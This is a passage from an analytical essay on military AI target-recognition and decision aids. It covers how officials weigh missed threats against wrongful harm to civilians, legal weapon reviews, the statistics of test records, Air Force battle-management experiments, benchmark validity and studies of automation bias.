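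A different test score won't settle the matter. B has the higher overall accuracy, 97.1% against 95%, but that score counts every error equally, which is a weight of 1. A scores higher, 95% against 89.5%, on another common measure, the average of the accuracy on hostile objects and the accuracy on civilian ones. With nine civilian objects for every hostile one, that average counts a miss nine times as heavily as a wrong flag. A tester who reports only one of these scores has chosen a weight, perhaps without noticing.

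Experience with the aid does not show how much weight to give each kind of error either. A platoon that has lost a vehicle to a tank the aid missed knows the harm that error does, and may want setting A. But the people in the 36 civilian objects never use the aid, so no survey of its users will include them.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing what might result from each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result matters. They would leave most of the work in the first three steps to machines and reserve the fourth for people.

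They also suggest a way to find out a commander's values. A commander might give 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying two carriers and losing two jets would score the same as destroying one carrier and losing none. If the commander strongly prefers one of those outcomes, the points need adjusting. The Army could find its weight for the aid in the same way, by asking a general to choose between pairs of outcomes until both outcomes in a pair seem equally bad.

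### Why the choice comes before the battle

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Santoro (2026) describes soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van may carry explosives or a family. Santoro argues that the balance between missed threats and wrongful harm must be set beforehand, through doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability, because operators under time pressure can't set it consistently.

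Two soldiers may interpret the same probability differently. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical drone that gives three approaching men a 59% chance of being hostile. One soldier might treat that as roughly even odds and another as near certainty. Without a common rule, whether the men live could depend on which soldier reads the number.

Someone also has to choose a threshold before the aid can work. If no official does, the integrator will, and may treat the choice as a technical detail. NDU Press (2021) describes a similar shift, in which automation moves ethical choices from users back to engineers and policymakers at the design stage.

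Santoro would go further and have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, instead of approving or overriding individual targets. This part of the argument depends on operators having no more information than the system, but a gunner might know that a friendly convoy is due at noon. The Army can fix the weight in advance and still let the gunner use that knowledge to decide what this particular van is.

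### Values in the rules of engagement

Armed forces already write such choices into their rules of engagement, which restrict when and how troops may use force. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that these rules are stricter than the law of war because they add policy and operational limits, usually for a particular battlefield.

For some years, American rules set a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of civilian casualties an operation could be expected to cause before its commander had to seek higher approval, sometimes from the president. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, the military worked out the number in secret and the president and defense secretary approved it. Investigators found that a strike in Hatra, Iraq, had violated a cutoff of zero.

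The cutoff covers civilians whom planners expect to harm when they attack a real target. A wrong flag creates a different danger, because the target itself is a civilian object. If planners believe a bus is a missile launcher in an empty field, they will expect no civilian deaths, and even a cutoff of zero won't stop the strike. So officials need a separate limit on misidentification, and Directive 3000.09 gives no figure for one.

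Israeli officers reportedly decided how much error and how many civilian deaths to accept in Gaza. Lavender is a system that marks people as suspected militants. Common Dreams, summarizing an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that officers accepted that it was right only 90% of the time. The army also decided that 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for each junior militant, according to Fortune (2024). The Israeli military told reporters that such systems are "merely tools for analysts," who must verify each target independently, according to The Washington Times (2024).

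If the investigation is right, accepting the other 10% was the officers' choice, made partly to save time, and did not follow from the 90% figure itself. The example also shows that people with the authority to make such a choice can make a bad one.

The law also limits the choice by prohibiting attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) emphasizes that the legality of each attack depends on the information reasonably available at the time. An approved error rate therefore can't excuse a strike on a particular house that the analyst has good reason to think is civilian.

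### What legal reviewers decide

Lawyers can also set conditions before a weapon reaches a battlefield. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances." Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that over 170 states have joined the protocol but cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel haven't joined but review weapons anyway.

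American reviews may miss software like Maven because they cover weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. Buchan would count a decision support system as a means of warfare if it helps to identify targets, even when people make the final decision. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue that the Geneva Conventions' general duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires a review whether or not a state has joined the protocol. They think this duty is a better fit than Article 36 for software that isn't clearly a weapon or that changes after fielding.

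A reviewer first checks whether a specific rule bans or restricts the system, and then whether it can comply with general rules, such as the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. Often the reviewer can approve the system only under certain conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist for using the vehicle only in the conditions in which it works, and the military can write those conditions into its rules of engagement. For the aid, a reviewer might allow setting A in open desert and only setting B near a town.

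No treaty sets a required level of accuracy, so these conditions involve a value judgment as well as a legal one. The reviewer can't make that judgment sensibly unless testers provide error rates for each setting and break them down. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (2025) recommends measuring accuracy separately for each subgroup and comparing the test data with the conditions the system will meet. Setting B wrongly flags only 1% of civilian objects overall, but if all nine are among 30 ambulances, it wrongly flags 30% of the ambulances.

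Reviewers also need to know how analysts handle the aid's flags. If analysts catch two-thirds of the wrong flags and discard none of the right ones, setting A exposes only 12 more civilian objects to attack than setting B, and the weight at which A becomes preferable falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Testers can find out how analysts handle the flags only by testing the aid and the analysts together.

Engineers have to explain how they trained the model and where it is likely to fail. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private companies hold much of this information, and that trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep it from the reviewer. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to show that a system is predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit it to defensive use or stable surroundings, require constant human control, or refuse it. This is a sensible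 default, since otherwise a company could get looser conditions by withholding its data.

Reviewers must also hear about changes to a system. Buchan thinks an existing system needs a new review only after a material change, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Switching the aid from B to A changes only one number in the software, but it produces five times as many wrong flags on civilian objects. That switch should count as a material change even under Buchan's narrower test.

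### Experts disagree about the weight

Lawyers and officers can't claim to know how much weight civilian harm should carry. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey in which 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. According to the published study, *Unreliable protection* (2020), neither the academics nor the officers converged on an answer. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

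People agree more about extreme cases. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It wrote that nobody may bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and that a farmer plowing nearby shouldn't rule out a strike on an ammunition dump. The committee expected a human rights lawyer and a combat commander to weigh lives differently in cases between these extremes, and proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

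The officials' claim therefore has to rest on authority instead of expertise. A general can impose one weight on every unit, and an elected government can overrule the general. Elected officials can also change the law, while legal reviews, as Goussac and Liivoja argue, only apply existing rules. Congress, unlike a legal reviewer, can decide how much human involvement the law should demand of American forces, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges it to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions.

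Secrecy weakens this democratic argument. Governments often classify their legal reviews and casualty limits, so voters can't see or object to them. Governments have good reasons to hide the limits, since an enemy who knew them could arrange its forces to exploit them. But a government could say who chose the limits and how often someone reviews them, and could show them to legislators in private.

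### Blame

Plummer objects that officials would define trustworthiness in a way that ensures someone else can take the blame. Officials do have this incentive. One who would lose their job over a bombed bus, but not over an ambush, has a reason to choose setting B even when A would be better for everyone. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon center for security studies, warns of a danger in the other direction, that leaders may use confidence scores and validation procedures as "moral insulation," so that violence feels technically authorized and nobody feels that they chose it.

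Putting the choice in writing helps with both problems if the document is specific. An official who signs a statement that the aid is "validated" admits to very little. Signing for setting A means accepting 45 wrongly flagged civilian objects in order to miss only five hostile ones, and signing for setting B means accepting 20 misses. DeWees and colleagues would also have decision-makers document such trade-offs, so that an identifiable person remains responsible.

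### Situations nobody planned for

A threshold that suits one battlefield may be wrong for the next. Suppose the unit moves to a town with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are again hostile, and the aid's error rates stay the same. Setting A still finds 15 more hostile objects than B, but now it wrongly flags 396 more civilian ones. Choosing A would be justified only if a miss counts more than 26.4 times as much as a wrong flag.

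Officials can avoid this problem by fixing the weight given to each kind of error and letting the setting vary. If they decide that a miss counts five times as much as a wrong flag, the unit should use A on the first battlefield and B in the town. The commander needs an estimate of how many civilians are present, but doesn't have to decide what their lives are worth.

Sometimes the weight should change, because missing a missile heading for a crowded ship does far more harm than missing a truck. The American military has allowed for such differences before. In Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), officials described a sliding scale of allowable civilian casualties that depended on the target's value and location. The Pentagon also let the war's commander approve more of the riskier strikes, since targets could escape while headquarters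 deliberated. It dropped the numerical cutoff for civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported.

*The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore, 2019) proposes letting commanders switch between slower systems that people can follow and faster ones that they can't. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, crews were ordered to fire only manually, and the attacks on friendly aircraft stopped. The paper adds that relying on manual firing might not have been possible against a stronger Iraqi military. Officials could approve both modes in advance, along with the circumstances that justify each, and leave the commander to recognize those circumstances.

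None of this covers a situation that nobody imagined. Santoro replies that if events are too strange for a model trained on extensive data, a tired operator is unlikely to do better. That may be true of identifying the van, but an operator can also hold fire, call for help or switch the aid off. A rule written in advance should specify which of these to do when the system encounters something unfamiliar.

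### Officials who don't understand the system

Commanders and their lawyers often lack technical training. Buchan doubts that they could properly review a complex AI system on the battlefield, where they may have no experts to consult. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias at West Point and among the public, raises the possibility that the average officer knows too little about AI to understand its risks at a technical level.

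An official can decide whether finding 15 more hostile objects is worth 36 more wrong flags without understanding a neural network, but needs to know how reliable those two numbers are. If the testers never ran the aid in smoke, the true figures there could be far worse, and a general who has seen only the table could approve a trade-off that the aid can't deliver. A tester should therefore give the general the test conditions along with the figures, and should be free to say that nobody knows the error rate in smoke.

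## What tests and field use can each show about failures

The precision of a tester's estimate of the aid's error rate in smoke depends first on how many trials the tester has run in smoke. A gunner's confidence in the aid also depends on how many times the gunner has used it, although few gunners keep count. For both, simple arithmetic shows how strong the evidence from an error-free record is.

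### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, on every use, and the uses don't affect one another. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

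A single user rarely gets near those numbers. If a system fails 5% of the time, about 36% of its users will see no failures in their first 20 uses.

| Clean record | Failure rate it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One crew, 20 uses | Below 14% | Rare failures, and errors the crew didn't notice |
| Testers, 300 trials on a range | Below 1% | Conditions the range can't reproduce |
| 100 crews together, 2,000 uses | Below 0.15% | Errors that no crew noticed |
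| Engineers, 30,000 stored images | Below 0.01% | Anything unlike the images, and how crews use the aid |

Commanders and officials seldom have such a record of their own, so they depend on the other groups.

The crew is much better at finding failures when they are common. If the enemy brings in a jammer that freezes the aid's display on 20% of missions, a crew has a 99% chance of seeing it freeze at least once in 20 missions. Even 30,000 trials on a range without that jammer would not reveal the problem. Field use finds frequent, visible failures in new conditions quickly, while tests are better for finding rare failures in conditions that testers thought to stage.

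Requiring a test with no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time fails half as often as a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which calculates how many random test cases a safety claim needs, therefore limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. A test that allows up to 12 failures in 2,000 trials would pass this good system 79% of the time and a system that fails 1% of the time only 4% of the time, but it needs nearly seven times as many trials.

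Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a drug trial reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The 3/n rule accounts only for the number of patients. Similarly, a crew that never checks the aid's labels will report no wrong ones, however often it uses the aid.

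### Alerts when targets are rare

Half of the aid's "tank" labels were wrong in the valley where one vehicle in ten was a tank, and that share can be higher even for a better aid when targets are rarer. An aid's *sensitivity* is the share of targets that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other objects that it does not flag. Suppose an aid scores 95% on both in an area with 10,000 objects, of which 1 in 100 is a target. It flags 95 of the 100 targets, but also 5% of the 9,900 other objects, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are right, or about 16%.

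Testers could easily get a much better figure from the same aid. If they put 500 targets among 1,000 objects on a range, the aid would flag 475 targets and 25 other objects, so 95% of its alerts would be right. Testers use many targets because measuring how many the aid misses would take far too long if only one object in 100 were a target. But before they tell a commander how likely an alert is to be right, they have to recalculate the result for the mix of objects the unit will meet. In this area, the aid's specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99% for half of its alerts to be right.

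Even a crew that looked for misses would have difficulty finding them, because only five of the 9,410 objects the aid leaves unflagged are targets, or about one in 1,900.

### When the sums mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, and military trials often aren't. A platoon that makes 300 sightings in one afternoon may be seeing the same six vehicles on the same road in the same light. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that software failures can cluster when a system receives a run of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault. In their model, if a system fails 1% of the time overall and has a 90% chance of failing on the next trial after each failure, it has a 73% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. With independent trials, that chance would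 be 5%.

More trials of the same kind may not help. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor could have in a driverless car's software when the assessor had some doubt that the trials were independent. As the number of trials without a failure grew, confidence rose at first but eventually fell, because a very long run without failures could also come from prolonged easy conditions. Three hundred sightings spread over 30 days and several sites are therefore much better evidence than 300 from one afternoon.

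The failure rate also depends on the weather and other conditions, so *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, calculates separate rates for different situations. If 285 of the aid's 300 failure-free trials took place in clear air and 15 in smoke, the record supports a failure rate below 1% only for that mix of weather. The smoky trials alone support only a failure rate below 18% in smoke.

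In war, the enemy chooses some of the conditions. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 on the range carries camouflage netting that fools the aid. The netting adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, and the testers may never notice it. Once the enemy learns that the netting works, it will put netting on every tank it can. The error rate can then rise steeply even though nobody has changed the software, and no number of earlier trials would have protected against that.

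Updates also weaken old evidence. An aid updated every 90 days, like Maven, would need about 333 failure-free trials a day to support a failure rate "below 1 in 10,000" for each version before the next one arrived. The versions have much in common, so discarding all earlier results would be wasteful, but it would be reckless to treat the versions as identical.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much old evidence is worth when a driverless car goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, an assessor was 90% sure that the car was no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. For that assessor, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure were worth about as much as 120 in summer. Further winter driving added less and less, because it couldn't remove the assessor's doubt about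 whether summer was as safe.

In the example, the season changes but the software stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends similar methods to new versions of a driverless car, using what the assessor knows about how the old and new versions' failure rates are related. For the target-recognition aid, that knowledge could come from running both versions on the same images, which is a job for engineers.

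### Strikes that nobody checks

These calculations depend on knowing which uses failed, but operators seldom learn what they actually fired on. A gunner who destroys a truck that the aid labeled a tank may even trust the aid more afterward.

Checking only the strikes that are easy to inspect can be nearly as misleading. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes on the aid's advice, 200 in open desert and 800 in towns. The aid is wrong in 2% of the desert strikes and 12% of the town strikes, or 100 strikes in all. If inspectors can reach all the wrecks in the desert and none in the towns, they would find an error rate of 2%, when the overall rate is 10%.

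| How the force counts | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|
| It treats every unchecked strike as correct | 0.4% |
| It counts only the strikes it checked | 2% |
| It knows the truth about all 1,000 | 10% |

If the force instead chose 100 strikes at random and investigated each one thoroughly, it would find about 10 wrong ones. Some of those investigations would be slow and dangerous, but without them the force can't learn the error rate in towns from experience.

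Good logs make such investigations easier. Salako and Muhammad describe what developers could record each time a driverless car's safety monitor decides whether to brake: the software version, the sensor data the monitor received, and the driving conditions. Analysts then apply a rule, fixed in advance, to decide what the monitor should have done. When the monitor lets the car continue, later sensor data usually show whether it should have braked. When it brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to use the earlier data to work out what would have happened without it.

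Similarly, a strike destroys much of the evidence about what the vehicle was. The aid should therefore save its images from before the shot, its label, its version and the threshold the integrator chose. An American road trial of vehicle warning systems shows that such a record is practical. It logged sensor data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts later used the recordings to separate valid alerts from false and missed ones.

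The log should also record what kind of error occurred. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. A cautious assessor who distinguishes false alarms from misses then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. An assessor who lumps the two together needs only about a thousandth as many, and so reaches a dangerously optimistic conclusion. No military log will cover that many decisions, but a log that doesn't distinguish between types of error would be a poor guide for an army that cares more about one type than the other.

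Pooling logs across units would improve operators' evidence the most. If an aid fails 5% of the time and 100 crews each use it 20 times, about 36 crews will never see it fail and may recommend it. The crews' combined 2,000 uses would include about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate at between 4% and 6% if the failures are independent. Analysts could also compare failures in smoke and in clear air, which no single crew could do from 20 uses.

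The pool has to include successful uses too, because a failure rate depends on the total number of uses. The repository in the Senate's draft defense act would collect failures and near misses, but 100 failures could mean a rate of 5% in 2,000 uses or 0.01% in a million. Someone also has to run the repository and analyze its contents. DOT&E wants better data collection even on its own test ranges, so that testers can reconstruct what happened. It also says that measuring the risks of AI will take more people skilled in software integration and data analysis.

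### The Air Force's DASH experiments

An experiment can avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer by giving crews a simulated battle and grading what they do. The Air Force ran three such experiments in 2025, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight, and software developers from companies and the Air Force.

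*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes the first experiment. Crews fought a simulated battle with their existing tools to set a baseline, then fought similar but not identical battles with software that developers had written during the two-week event. In the second experiment, developers watched crews at work before designing their tools, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results of the third experiment, which included American, Canadian and British operators.

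| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Match a weapon and aircraft or other platform to a target | Draw up complete courses of action |
| Speed | Average decision time fell to a seventh | About 8 seconds with the software, 16 minutes for operators | Under a minute with the software, about 19 minutes for people |
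| Quality | Three times as many valid solutions, with error rates similar to people's | 10 options against 3, but not all of them workable | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of people's |

The gains in speed are large enough to take seriously. The crews did the run without AI first, so practice may explain part of the first result, but probably not all of it.

The evidence on quality is weaker. A Space Force general told The War Zone that the software in the second experiment could propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud that would block its sensor. In the third experiment, the Air Force did not fully include weather in the simulation, and people introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so a tool can do well there without being able to account for cloud.

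Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives more reasons for caution about the 97% and 48%. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the problems deliberately took operators outside their normal training. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and had about 20 pages of new material to read. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, while the people had to remember it all under pressure.

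So the comparison pitted prepared software against unprepared people. That may fairly represent a sudden crisis, but it doesn't show that the tool would beat an experienced staff on a familiar problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

Singling out the best tool's score also makes the software look more reliable than it is. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans behind the 97%. If 32 of 33 plans were valid, the tool's true rate could plausibly be as low as 84%. If seven teams' tools each produced 33 plans and each had a true rate of 85%, there would be about a one in five chance that the best one scored at least 32 by luck. The Air Force could check this by testing the winning tool on a new set of problems.

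Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, or made-up outputs. If the team checked 100 plans, the true hallucination rate could still be almost 3% under the 3/n rule. These experiments can show that a tool saves time and reveal common faults such as the infrared mistake, but they are far too small to rule out rare disasters.

Later experiments have added few published numbers. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), Ohlund said that analysis of a May 2026 follow-up was still under way, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a sprint in which software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but gives no results. Ohlund now wants to give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would make the experiments more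 like war, but would also make it harder to say which plans were valid.

### Continuous benchmarking

The Air Force can't stage a two-week experiment for every new version of a model. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks scored in a common way, is much easier to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon benchmark models before awarding a contract and continue after deployment. A central repository would let evaluators compare versions over time. Some benchmarks would simulate conditions in a particular region, and others would score people and models working together.

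The memo builds on a pilot program that the Pentagon began with the company Scale AI in 2024, but calls for the department to take over the lead from vendors. According to the memo, experts haven't agreed on how often to retest a deployed model. Even a model that hasn't changed needs retesting when the enemy changes its vehicles or tactics.

This would be a clear improvement on what Kane and Chaudhry call "test now, deploy forever," if a better score means fewer failures in the field. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that it always does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark for "military planning," for example, might mostly reward knowledge of doctrine, in which case a high score would be irrelevant to planning or even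 misleading.

One way to check whether benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the ability they are meant to measure, is to see whether benchmarks for the same ability agree with one another and differ from benchmarks for other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) did this for 56 benchmarks. It compared groups of benchmarks because few, if any, have been shown to be valid, and agreement with a single invalid benchmark would not show that another is valid. Even good agreement within a group would not show that any benchmark in it predicts performance in combat.

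*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a benchmark score is normally used to infer how a system will perform on new cases drawn at random from the same kind of data. Any wider claim needs its own justification, and that includes claims about performance on a battlefield, where cases are not drawn this way.

Evidence from outside the military is similar. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. The study shows that a good score doesn't guarantee reliable usefulness, but it can't show how common such failures are because it covered only a selection of documented cases.

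Military benchmarks avoid some of these problems by using military questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial language models on 519 questions based on military doctrine and found critical gaps in how well they followed the legal and ethical rules of military operations. The questions fall into 12 categories of about 43 each. Answering all 43 correctly would show only that a model's failure rate on similar questions was below about 7%. *WARBENCH* (2026) based its scenarios on real conflicts and found that real-world deployment constraints severely damaged models' tactical decisions. A model that does well in a data center could therefore do much worse on the equipment a unit takes to the field.

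Benchmarks that leave out people also don't measure how operators affect a system's performance. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a program in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that such outputs pass through human operators, whose reliance on the system affects how well it performs.

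The Pentagon could compare benchmark scores with checked logs from the field to see how well its benchmarks predict errors. On a 90-day update cycle, two years of logs would cover eight versions of the aid. If the versions with higher scores did not make fewer errors in similar conditions, evaluators would have good reason to change the benchmark before using it to approve a ninth.

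## How well military users' trust matches a system's reliability

An accurate benchmark score is of little use if operators follow a system when they should doubt it, or ignore it when it is right. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Both errors can kill people. In 2003, Patriot battery crews let mistaken engagements go ahead. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

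Most warnings about military AI concern automation bias, but aversion can cause more errors. The soldier in the earlier example does best by following the imaginary aid in clear air and ignoring it in smoke. In 100 sightings, 80 of them in clear air, always following the aid would lead to 2 fewer correct identifications than this approach, and never following it would lead to 8 fewer. If half the sightings were in smoke, either mistake would lead to 5 fewer.

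Following wrong advice isn't always bias. A gunner who can't see the vehicle but knows that the aid is right 90% of the time should follow it, even though he will be wrong one time in ten. An experiment can demonstrate bias only if participants have some other way to tell that the advice is wrong.

The results matter for Plummer's proposal to make operators' confidence the decisive standard, because that confidence is good evidence about a system only if it rises and falls with the system's performance.

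### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft in partly hidden pictures. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and trained for the task, and others as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

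Only some rounds in such an experiment can reveal a mistake in how a person uses advice. The table shows 100 rounds for an imaginary participant whose first answer is right 80% of the time.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | 40 rounds: nothing to change | 40 rounds: changing the answer is a mistake |
| First answer is wrong | 10 rounds: keeping the answer is a mistake | 10 rounds: adviser and participant make the same error |

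Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They conclude that automation bias peaks among people who know a little, and compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

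These percentages count every change of answer, including changes that corrected a mistake. They therefore show who follows AI advice most readily, not necessarily who follows it wrongly. Many participants also had good reason to follow the advice, because they were nearly guessing and the system had supposedly been tested extensively. In practice they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%.

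The evidence is also limited for people who know a lot about AI. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the fall to 16% depends on a small group.

Another result from the same experiment is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the changes that altered the outcome corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. The share of corrections rose to nearly 70% as background increased. Participants with more background were using the advice more selectively, as calibrated trust requires.

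Participants with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to follow the algorithm described as extensively tested than the one described as still in testing. The description made less difference to participants with below-average trust. A good report from the operational test office may therefore have the least effect on operators with low trust in AI, who most need to hear it.

### West Point cadets and the public

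In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports the results. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

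| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from any source | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

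The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 8.3% is the more useful figure because it leaves out rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could make this error. It is imprecise, though, because the cadets made only 20 such errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

Cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed most of the difference in how they behaved. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public but more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

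Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, and in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. The researchers take the difference as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, and in a well-run army it would be. But because the cadets relied on what they were told about testing, a misleading test report would probably have misled them more than it would have misled the public.

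The researchers concluded from the similar figures for correct advice, 44.4% and 45.1%, that cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as anyone else. They acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. A possibly larger problem is that the count appears to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, and there were only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice.

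If the cadets were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, and half the advice was right, they would already have agreed with correct advice in about 38.5% of all rounds. Correct advice would have contradicted them in another 11.5%, and they would have rejected it in about 6%, or roughly half of those rounds. The same calculation for the public gives a rejection rate of about 80%. These are only estimates, because people may have done better or worse in the timed rounds than during practice, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

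The reason the cadets did better is uncertain. They were much better at the task, and someone who can identify an aircraft needs advice less. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, stated trust, age and sex. None of those factors predicted who followed wrong advice, not even background in AI, which was central to Horowitz and Kahn's earlier theory. However, this analysis looked only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a peak among people with a moderate background in AI.

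Military training may explain the remaining gap, but so may other differences between the groups. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been keener than the rest.

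The cadets, whose average age was 22, were also not yet operators, and few can have worked in a targeting cell. A sergeant who had used a real version of the imaginary aid for a year may be better at spotting its errors, or may have stopped checking for them.

### When people can see for themselves

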